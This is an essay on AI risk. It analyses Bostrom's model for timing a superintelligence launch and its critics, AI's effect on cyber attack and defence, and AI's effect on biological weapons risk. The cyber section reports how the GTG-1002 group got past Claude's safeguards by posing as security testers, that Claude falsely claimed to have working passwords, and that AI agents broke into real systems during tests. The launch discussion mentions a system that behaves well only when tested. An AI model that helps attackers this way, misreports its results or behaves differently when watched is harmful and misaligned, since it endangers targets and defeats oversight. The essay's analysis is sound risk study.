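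In this calculation, a year in which 1% of people die is as bad as a 1% chance that everyone dies. That is correct if the aim is to add up the remaining years of people now alive. For someone who wants humanity to survive, the 1% chance of extinction is worse, because births and civilisation continue after ordinary deaths but end with extinction.

The constant rate of 2.5% is also too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of a world population of 8 billion. Most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of those 40 years, not at a steady rate starting today. Because the formula depends on how many people die while they wait, using the present death rate changes the answer considerably:

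| Hazard counted | Yearly rate | Launch when the risk has fallen to | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction only | 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years |
| All deaths, at today's actual rate | 0.8% | 6.5% | 11 years |
| All deaths, at Bostrom's constant rate | 2.5% | 19.4% | 3.5 months |
| All deaths, if medicine cut Bostrom's rate by 90% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 24 years |

Because the death rate of today's population will rise as people age, the true wait in the second row would be slightly shorter, but still about ten years.

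People also have sharply conflicting interests that an average doesn't show. Healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries already have the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. If they care only about their own lifespan, they lose almost nothing by waiting until they begin to age, and the launch becomes safer in the meantime. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, people with ten years left to live should prefer an immediate launch at any risk below about 50%. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry. He thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of justice do, strengthens the case for speed.

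Discounting the future instead lengthens the best delay in this model, because it reduces the value of the long life after a successful launch. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for a 20% launch risk rises from three and a half months to almost two and a half years. Bostrom also considers that people may value their first extra decades of life more than decades many centuries later. This favors more caution too, though in his results the best delay for moderate risks usually remains under ten years.

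### Fast at first, then slow

The models so far assume that people could launch a superintelligence today. Bostrom therefore adds two stages, one before anyone can build it and one after people can build it but before they use it widely. He expects alignment research to progress fastest early in the second stage, when researchers can study the actual system and use it for help. He expects the easy discoveries to run out after some weeks or months, and progress to become very slow after several years.

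If this is right, a month of delay just after the system exists is worth more than a month of delay today. Bostrom advises developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it in full, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some, people should speed up development to leave time for the pause.

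A pause also gives researchers time to find out how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, nobody knows whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers test the system each time they cut the remaining risk by a fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to the risk that is left. A system that starts at 20% passes the first three tests about 66% of the time, while one that starts at 80% passes them about 10% of the time. A rule for responding to the results is then better than a launch date fixed in advance. But the tests can't reliably distinguish a risk of 20% from one of 10%, and they are useful only if the people in charge are prepared to wait after a failure. The assumption that the chance of failing equals the risk would also be wrong for a system that behaved well only during tests.

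The advice assumes that somebody can stop at the right moment. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because this requires no new authority and ends by itself. He admits that nobody knows who is ahead and that any lead is only a few months. An international ban could last longer, but he worries that it would become permanent or require a dangerous amount of surveillance. Computers and algorithms might also keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. If a pause is impossible, going "swift to harbor" only brings the launch forward. Bostrom says that the models don't support any particular policy.

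The world might also become more dangerous just before superintelligence arrives, because weaker AI systems could help people make biological weapons or run swarms of armed drones. Bostrom considers this rise in danger more likely than a sudden fall in death rates thanks to AI-assisted medicine, because new treatments need years of clinical trials. The added danger would make the optimal pause shorter.

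### Who counts, and who decides?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström finds Bostrom's conclusion abhorrent. He is surprised that a philosopher known for his concern about the enormous number of people who might live in the future now counts only those already alive. Bostrom states this limit openly, but Häggström thinks it lets him give readers an argument for rushing ahead and then, if anyone objects, answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

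In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it helps to examine one part at a time. He had planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but left them out because the paper was already long. He pointed out that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. One critic accepted this but replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

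The critic is right, and even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer for those who come after them. In Bostrom's model, with a launch risk of 20% that falls at 10% a year, they could wait between ten and eleven years instead of three and a half months. The risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 7%. Life expectancy in the model changes slowly near its maximum, so people can wait much longer and lose little of it while the launch risk keeps falling.

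Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people alive today want for themselves. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't accept even 1%. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake and they might prefer an earlier one for hers. His argument leaves out people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died, and people who don't want to live in such a transformed world.

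The comparison with surgery is also weak because surgeons normally need their patients' consent. The developers of a superintelligence would affect 8 billion people at once, most of whom have never agreed to it. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, so he suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree. Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. Voters could misunderstand the risk, but so could the few people who would otherwise decide.

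Other critics questioned what happens after the launch. Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model would then favour killing 97% of people immediately if the other 3% each lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would be 42 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this, so average life expectancy is a poor guide when the benefits go to only a few. Some critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The model omits these outcomes, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

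Several people also complained that the paper neglects other ways to live longer, such as ordinary research on ageing or freezing people until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a good reason to wait longer. But he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen, and noted that research on ageing has been slow so far.

### If the launch would fail

Yudkowsky no longer thinks that anyone should try to build superintelligence soon. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. In a review titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains that they mean a superintelligence built with methods similar to today's, not today's systems. They think it would have both a reason and the ability to kill everyone.

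The objection is that people can't build a well-behaved superintelligence with present methods. The argument from order applies only to a superintelligence that behaves well, so both can be true. If the objection is right, launching a superintelligence would offer no protection against nuclear war or nanotechnology, however much good a friendly one would do.

At a launch risk of 99%, even Bostrom's simplest model favours not launching, because 1% of 1,400 years is 14 years, less than the 40 years people would otherwise have. The timing model still allows a later launch, at a date that depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. If the risk falls at 10% a year, people should wait 16 years and launch at 19%. If it falls at 1% a year, they should wait about 35 years and launch at 69%, because by Bostrom's count a 31% chance of 1,400 years is still worth far more than 40 years. Someone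 who counts only extinction, at a hazard of 0.1% a year, should wait about 240 years and launch at 9%.

Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom about policy as well as about how likely the first launch is to fail. They want governments to ban advanced AI development worldwide, including the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have no time limit, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The ban would need almost unanimous cooperation, and in 2006 Yudkowsky thought unanimous cooperation was impossible. But if he and Soares are right about the danger, the local strategy he preferred then is worse than useless, because a single successful project would be enough to kill everyone.

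Bostrom reports that they would also like to create a group of genetically engineered geniuses before superintelligence arrives, to help humanity through the transition. In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky considered making people smarter first and agreed that it would help with almost everything else. But he expected it to take too long, and compared it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747 instead of building an aeroplane. He thought deliberately waiting for it was a bad strategy if AI was easier.

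Genetically engineered children would need at least 20 years to grow up. If the risk of human extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, waiting that long would carry about a 2% chance of extinction. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would also die in those 20 years, mostly from the diseases and old age that Bostrom hopes a superintelligence could cure.

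## Does AI help defenders of computer systems more than attackers?

Bostrom expected weaker AI systems to make the world more dangerous shortly before superintelligence arrives. Computer security is a good place to look for this effect, because AI already finds large numbers of flaws in real software, which companies can fix and criminals can exploit. Few cyberattacks come close to an existential catastrophe, but hospitals, banks and power grids all run on software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's announcement of a security programme, estimates that cybercrime costs roughly $500 billion a year.

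### Why finding a flaw helps both sides

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets somebody misuse it, for example to read other people's passwords. An attacker who finds a flaw can use it until somebody notices, unless the company responsible for the program has found and repaired it first. Both sides search for flaws in the same way, so a better search tool helps both.

After finding a flaw in a program, defenders have to confirm that it is real, write a repair (a "patch"), check that the repair breaks nothing else and install it on every computer that runs the program. Usually no single organisation does all of this. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, while the hospitals and factories that use it have to install the updates. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack, but needs only one computer that nobody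 has updated. A published repair can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was.

If AI speeds up the search for flaws but not the repairs, defenders may end up worse off. They can avoid this by getting the tool first and using the head start to find and repair flaws. Developers can also search a program before they release it, when no attacker has a copy. Which side benefits more depends on who has the tool first, how quickly developers write repairs and how quickly everyone else installs them.

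### What defenders have gained

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software totalling 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

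The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11, all in Java programs. CyberScoop reports that the teams repaired none of the six in C, an older language used for much of the internet's basic software. The contest did not test whether repairs would reach users' computers. DARPA arranged for the teams to publish all seven systems, so attackers can use them too.

An early success outside contests came in July 2025, when Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a serious flaw in SQLite, a database that runs on most phones. Until Big Sleep found the flaw, only attackers had known about it, and Google believed they were about to use it.

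The largest effort so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic thought AI could now find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have repaired both flaws. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders access to a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*.

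Organisations that maintain their own software have gained most clearly. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably had these fixes within weeks. Business customers of another Anthropic tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

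Open-source software has been much slower. Anthropic scans it with its own models, asks outside security firms to check some of the results and reports flaws to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since published those for November:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
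|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Repair installed by users | unknown | unknown |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 650 reports a month and repaired about 100 flaws a month. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers make repairs without announcing them. But Anthropic also has thousands of findings that it hasn't reported yet, because there are too few people to check them first. By May, several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

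VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher. The security company counted only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, with 15 added between September and November. Over the same two months, Anthropic's total of possible flaws grew by 11,813. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, accepts part of this criticism but argues that another part misreads the figures. The ledger lists 217 repairs, but Anthropic reports 629 on the same website. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

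The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the findings they checked to be real. But Poireault (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from an Anthropic scanning service. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. Both figures can be correct, because the scanning service sends its findings to maintainers before anyone else has checked them, and a security firm may count a mistake as a real flaw even if the maintainers consider it harmless. Volunteers have to spend time on every report, whether or not it describes a real flaw.

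In October 2026, Anthropic published much larger numbers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scanning added about 5,500, and over 33,000 of the total were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released more than 9,300 repairs. That is about 7% of the flaws, but the true share could be higher, because fewer than half of the partners in the survey said how many they had repaired, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

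None of these sources reports how many computers have received the repairs. Attackers can still exploit a repaired flaw on computers that haven't been updated, so nobody can yet say how much safer the programme has made the public.

### What attackers have gained

The best-known real attack using AI is an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. A group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to be security staff who were testing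 their clients' defences. Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had access to the records but also an interest in how the campaign was portrayed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures more systematically how well AI models can attack computer systems. In one of its tests, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. In the results for May, it succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts,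 which no model had done before.

Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, because a difference of six to three could easily be due to chance. The tests also start after the attacker has gained access to the network. A real company might keep the attacker out, or notice the intrusion and stop it partway. Even so, two years earlier the best models could barely do beginners' tasks.

AISI also tracks how long a cyber task can be before models fail at it, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold increase each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether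 this is a new, faster trend or a single jump.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model a rating of "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's own safety rules. This level is for models that could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The rating describes what the model could do without safeguards, so it doesn't mean that attackers have done it. (AI agents have also broken into real systems during tests, which is a different danger from misuse by criminals.)

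Attackers have used few of the flaws found with AI. VulnCheck found that they had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. In a broader count that Todd cites, they had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same as for flaws in general. Attackers choose flaws that are easy to reach and worth the trouble, so most flaws are of little use to them.

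But this evidence covers only flaws that researchers found and published, often after developers had repaired them. It misses any flaw that an attacker found with AI and used without being noticed. The low percentage shows that publishing AI's discoveries hasn't yet caused a wave of attacks, but it is weak evidence of how many flaws attackers have found for themselves.

### How long does a head start last?

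Restricting a model to defenders gives them a head start until someone else builds a similar one. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Open-weight models matter most here. Their developers publish the models' weights, the numbers that determine how they behave, so anyone can download a model, run it and remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models of 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* adds that the open models are also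 much cheaper to run.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026. Two models are a weak basis for that forecast, especially as Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

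How much a few months help depends on the speed of repairs. Suppose that defenders find a set of flaws on the first day and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the repairs every $h$ months. After $t$ months, the share still exposed is

$$E = 2^{-t/h}.$$

If half are repaired every two months, 25% are still exposed after four months and about 9% after seven. If it takes six months to repair half, 63% are still exposed after four months. Before anybody can install a repair, somebody has to write it, and the last two rows of the table allow two months for that:

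| Speed of repair | Exposed after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 2 months | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| Half every 6 months | 63% | 45% | 31% |
| Half every 2 months, after a 2-month wait | 50% | 18% | 6% |
| Half every 6 months, after a 2-month wait | 79% | 56% | 40% |

Four months of warning protect more systems when repairs are fast and not delayed than ten months do when repairs are slow. Speeding up updates can therefore help more than extending the lead over open-weight models. Defenders also have more control over the speed of updates than over the length of the lead, because no single company can stop others from publishing their models.

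The example assumes that defenders find every flaw on the first day, which is too optimistic. It also treats each system as if it had one set of repairs to install. Suppose a system has ten serious flaws in programs that update separately, and each flaw has a 91% chance of being repaired within seven months. An attacker might need only one unrepaired flaw, and the chance that all ten have been repaired by then is only about 39%.

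A head start also helps only people who have the tool. Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June and thinks that hundreds of thousands will eventually need the best tools. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals, with weaker safeguards at each higher level. Todd describes Anthropic's tests of these safeguards, in which models attempted multi-stage attacks. The public model's safeguards stopped every attempt at the first request, the lowest level's stopped 46 of 50, and the middle level's stopped none.

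Every organisation that joins can repair more systems, but it also gives attackers another account to steal or identity to fake. GTG-1002 had already pretended to do defensive work. Anthropic checks applicants and monitors how they use the models, and it reviews applications for the highest level of access with the US government. These checks take a few days for the lowest level and a few weeks for the middle one, so some defenders lose part of their head start while they wait.

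The same race has changed how long researchers keep flaws secret. They usually give developers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing anything about it. Anthropic will cut this to 30 days for serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company argues that secrecy now protects people for less time because different models increasingly find the same flaws. It reported in May that serious flaws take two weeks to repair on average, which would fit the new deadline. But that average can only include repaired flaws, and most of the reported open-source flaws are still unrepaired.

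Anthropic will also publish full technical details of a flaw 30 days after a fix comes out instead of 45. If half of the systems still without the fix install it every two months, 71% are still exposed when the details appear, compared with 59% under the old rule. The change makes sense if attackers would have found the flaw by then anyway, or if the deadline makes people update faster, but otherwise it helps attackers.

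### Could defence win in the long run?

Anthropic hopes that defenders can eventually gain a permanent advantage. The best reason for this hope is that developers can search a program for flaws before they release it. If they fix everything the best model finds, attackers with the same model will find little new. Different models also increasingly find the same flaws. This makes the present more dangerous, but it supports the argument, because fixing the flaws one model finds helps protect against attackers who use another.

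Developers would have to repeat the search whenever a better model appeared. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and today's best model finds 900, which the developers repair. If next year's model can find half of the remaining 100, whoever runs it first will have 50 flaws to repair or exploit. That is far fewer than 900, but the number would be higher if the developers had added new flaws in the meantime. AI also helps people write much more software, so the total number of flaws could grow even if each program becomes safer.

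Formal verification could end the race between attackers and defenders for some programs. Programmers write down what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it always does so. Another program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The core has about 8,700 lines of C, but the proof took about 200,000 lines and years of expert work. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require.

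A proof that software is correct covers only what people thought to specify, and it usually assumes that the hardware works correctly. It also can't stop someone from tricking an employee. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, an attacker took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to arrange a $1.5 million transfer. Flawless banking software would have carried out the transfer as instructed, but Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and prevent the fraud.

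An easier step is to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, such as writing data outside the space reserved for it. Anthropic lists this among the defensive uses of its models. Most of the flaws on its dashboard that have public catalogue entries are memory errors, so rewriting could remove a large share of these flaws without a proof for each program.

Fixing a flaw in software doesn't protect a computer until the fix is installed. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt at least a third of the NHS trusts in England, because many computers hadn't received the fix.

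Some systems may never receive their updates. Hospital scanners and factory controls can run for decades, sometimes after the company that made them has closed, and a power station can't restart its computers whenever a repair comes out. Even Anthropic's new deadlines include exceptions for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. If 10% of systems in the earlier example with fast repairs never get updated, the exposed share after seven months is 18% instead of 9%, and it never falls below 10%, however long defenders' head start is. As attackers' tools improve, many more people can exploit flaws in these systems that only experts could exploit before.

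Owners of such systems can still protect them in other ways, such as disconnecting a scanner from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity for remote access and keeping records that reveal intruders. These measures don't depend on repairing a particular flaw, so they also work against flaws nobody has found yet. Most of them were good advice long before AI could find flaws, and they are close to what Wildavsky meant by resilience.

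## Does AI make pandemics easier to prevent or easier to cause?

Biology is dual use, much like computer security. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a biological weapon is also used to make the antidote or vaccine.

Protecting people against a virus takes much longer than patching software. Researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and then billions of people have to agree to take it. AI can speed up some of these steps far more than others.

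### From the first infection to a vaccine

Somebody first has to notice the outbreak. In December 2019, automated systems picked up reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan at about the same time as the human editors of ProMED, a mailing list about disease outbreaks. An earlier warning would have been valuable, because if infections double every four days, officials who act two weeks sooner face about one eleventh as many. But the software needs reports to analyze, and officials have to act on what it finds, which most governments waited weeks to do after they were warned in early 2020.

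The recent evidence on AI and detection consists mostly of claims and plans. A start-up called Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired story listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If independent tests confirm this, the model would be useful in remote clinics. In 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private American body of former policymakers, published *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. The paper asks the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance and diagnosis, but it doesn't describe what already works.

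Once doctors know that a new disease exists, they need a test for it. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that AI-designed proteins can capture a pathogen from a sample, making it easier to detect. Laboratories still need reliable kits in large numbers. The first COVID-19 test kits the US government sent out in February 2020 were faulty, and many laboratories waited weeks for replacements.

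AI has helped most with design. Researchers have used it to design proteins that bind to influenza viruses and to the virus that causes Covid-19, which might lead to new treatments. According to War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, the biggest recent change is that more of these designs work in real life. If one design in 1,000 worked, a laboratory would have to test about 2,300 to have a 90% chance of finding a good one, compared with only 22 if one in ten worked.

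Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Doctors might one day use such viruses to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

AI is less good at deciding what to do in the laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents received the evidence available at the time and had to propose the next step. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints improved the answers, so the agents often had the knowledge but didn't use it. The grading assumes that the laboratory's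 own decision was correct, but another experiment might sometimes have been just as good. Gamow Labs, the company that published the test, also ran each agent only once per task.

However good AI becomes at design, it can save only the time that design takes. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how little that can be:

| Step, in 2020 | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of the virus's genome to finished vaccine design | 2 | Choosing the sequence |
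| Design to first volunteer | 63 | Making and checking a first batch |
| First volunteer to start of the final trial | 133 | Small trials of safety and dose |
| Final trial to US authorisation | 144 | Waiting for infections, then review |

The vaccine would have taken 340 days instead of 342 if an AI had designed it instantly. But scientists already knew coronaviruses well. AI could save much more time with a virus that nobody knows how to vaccinate against, such as HIV, which researchers have studied for more than 40 years without finding a vaccine.

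The final trial was slow because Moderna had to wait for people to fall ill. It gave about 15,000 volunteers the vaccine and 15,000 a placebo. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had developed Covid-19, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. If the disease had been half as common, Moderna would have needed twice as long or twice as many volunteers.

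Researchers can avoid the wait by deliberately infecting volunteers. A British team did this with 36 healthy young adults in 2021 to study how Covid-19 develops. Such trials need informed consent, which is hard to give when nobody knows how dangerous the disease is. They also reveal little about protection for old people or about rare side effects. Even a large trial can miss rare side effects. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, a standard statistical rule implies that it could still affect up to about one person in 5,000, or 1.6 million people out of 8 billion.

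Factories then have to make the vaccine. By the end of 2021, health workers had given roughly nine billion doses of Covid-19 vaccines. At that pace, giving everyone in the world two doses would take nearly two years. AI might help a factory find faults or a health ministry plan deliveries, but people still have to build the production lines and fill the vials.

Even a large supply of vaccines doesn't reach everyone. Rich countries ordered most of the early Covid-19 doses in advance, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. In the United States, where doses were free and plentiful, about a fifth of the population never took one.

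AI could help most before a pandemic begins. If it helps researchers design vaccines against whole families of viruses, they could do much of the safety testing and keep factories ready before an outbreak. When a new virus appeared, they would only have to finish the work. But somebody would have to pay for vaccines that might never be used, and that same problem keeps spending on pandemic preparedness too low.

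### A laboratory trial with beginners

Many people worry that AI will make pandemics easier to cause by teaching beginners skills that used to take years to learn. AI models do extremely well in written tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. But written tests don't measure the practical skill needed for laboratory work.

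In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the best AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. The trial used a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

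Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success in a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Plausible values range from 0.74, which would mean that AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

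The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect, because hardly anyone in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, expresses only some confidence that there was no large effect.

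The beginners may also have used the models badly. Those who used AI more did no better in the cell task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Someone with training might get much more out of the same model, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

The trial also did not test everything an attacker would need to do. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and used models without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Success in the trial would therefore not have meant success in an attack.

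The biggest reason not to rely on the result today is that the models have improved. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. That advice probably led to some of the failures that had looked like a lack of practical skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find a larger effect. That is plausible, but a beginner may still be unable to carry out correct advice.

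Computer-based tests have found larger effects. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog critique of one such study by Zhang and colleagues, reports that beginners got about 17% of biology tasks right with AI, compared with 5% without it. The blogger objects that 17% is still poor and that nobody in the study did any laboratory work. Both objections are fair, although the score would probably be higher with today's models.

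### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies don't have time to run a new eight-week trial each time they finish a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

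*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's policy, reports that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed the first threshold in April 2026. Anthropic has treated its strongest models since then the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model above CB-1 but below CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". The public version has extra safeguards that block dangerous biology requests, and vetted scientists can apply for a version with fewer restrictions.

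These judgements don't contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues tested models that were already about eight months old when they published their results, while Anthropic was judging newer ones. Anthropic also uses a different kind of evidence, combining automated tests with studies of how people use the model, and then has to decide what the results mean together.

The second threshold is especially hard to judge because there is no safe way to find out whether a model could help develop a new weapon. In an independent review, MCNAIR notes that the decision on Mythos 5.1 depends heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for this threshold that Anthropic had introduced since May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to company policies, adds that Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026. The old wording covered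 helping expert teams with moderate resources, while the new wording covers replacing world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold sounds harder to meet. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides whether its own products have crossed it.

There is little evidence of how attackers have used AI in biology. War on the Rocks mentions five cases that Anthropic disclosed, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude to help make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. We can't tell from such requests whether the users could have succeeded, or whether all of them meant harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so experts still disagree about how worried people should be.

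### Finding and mending a hole in DNA screening

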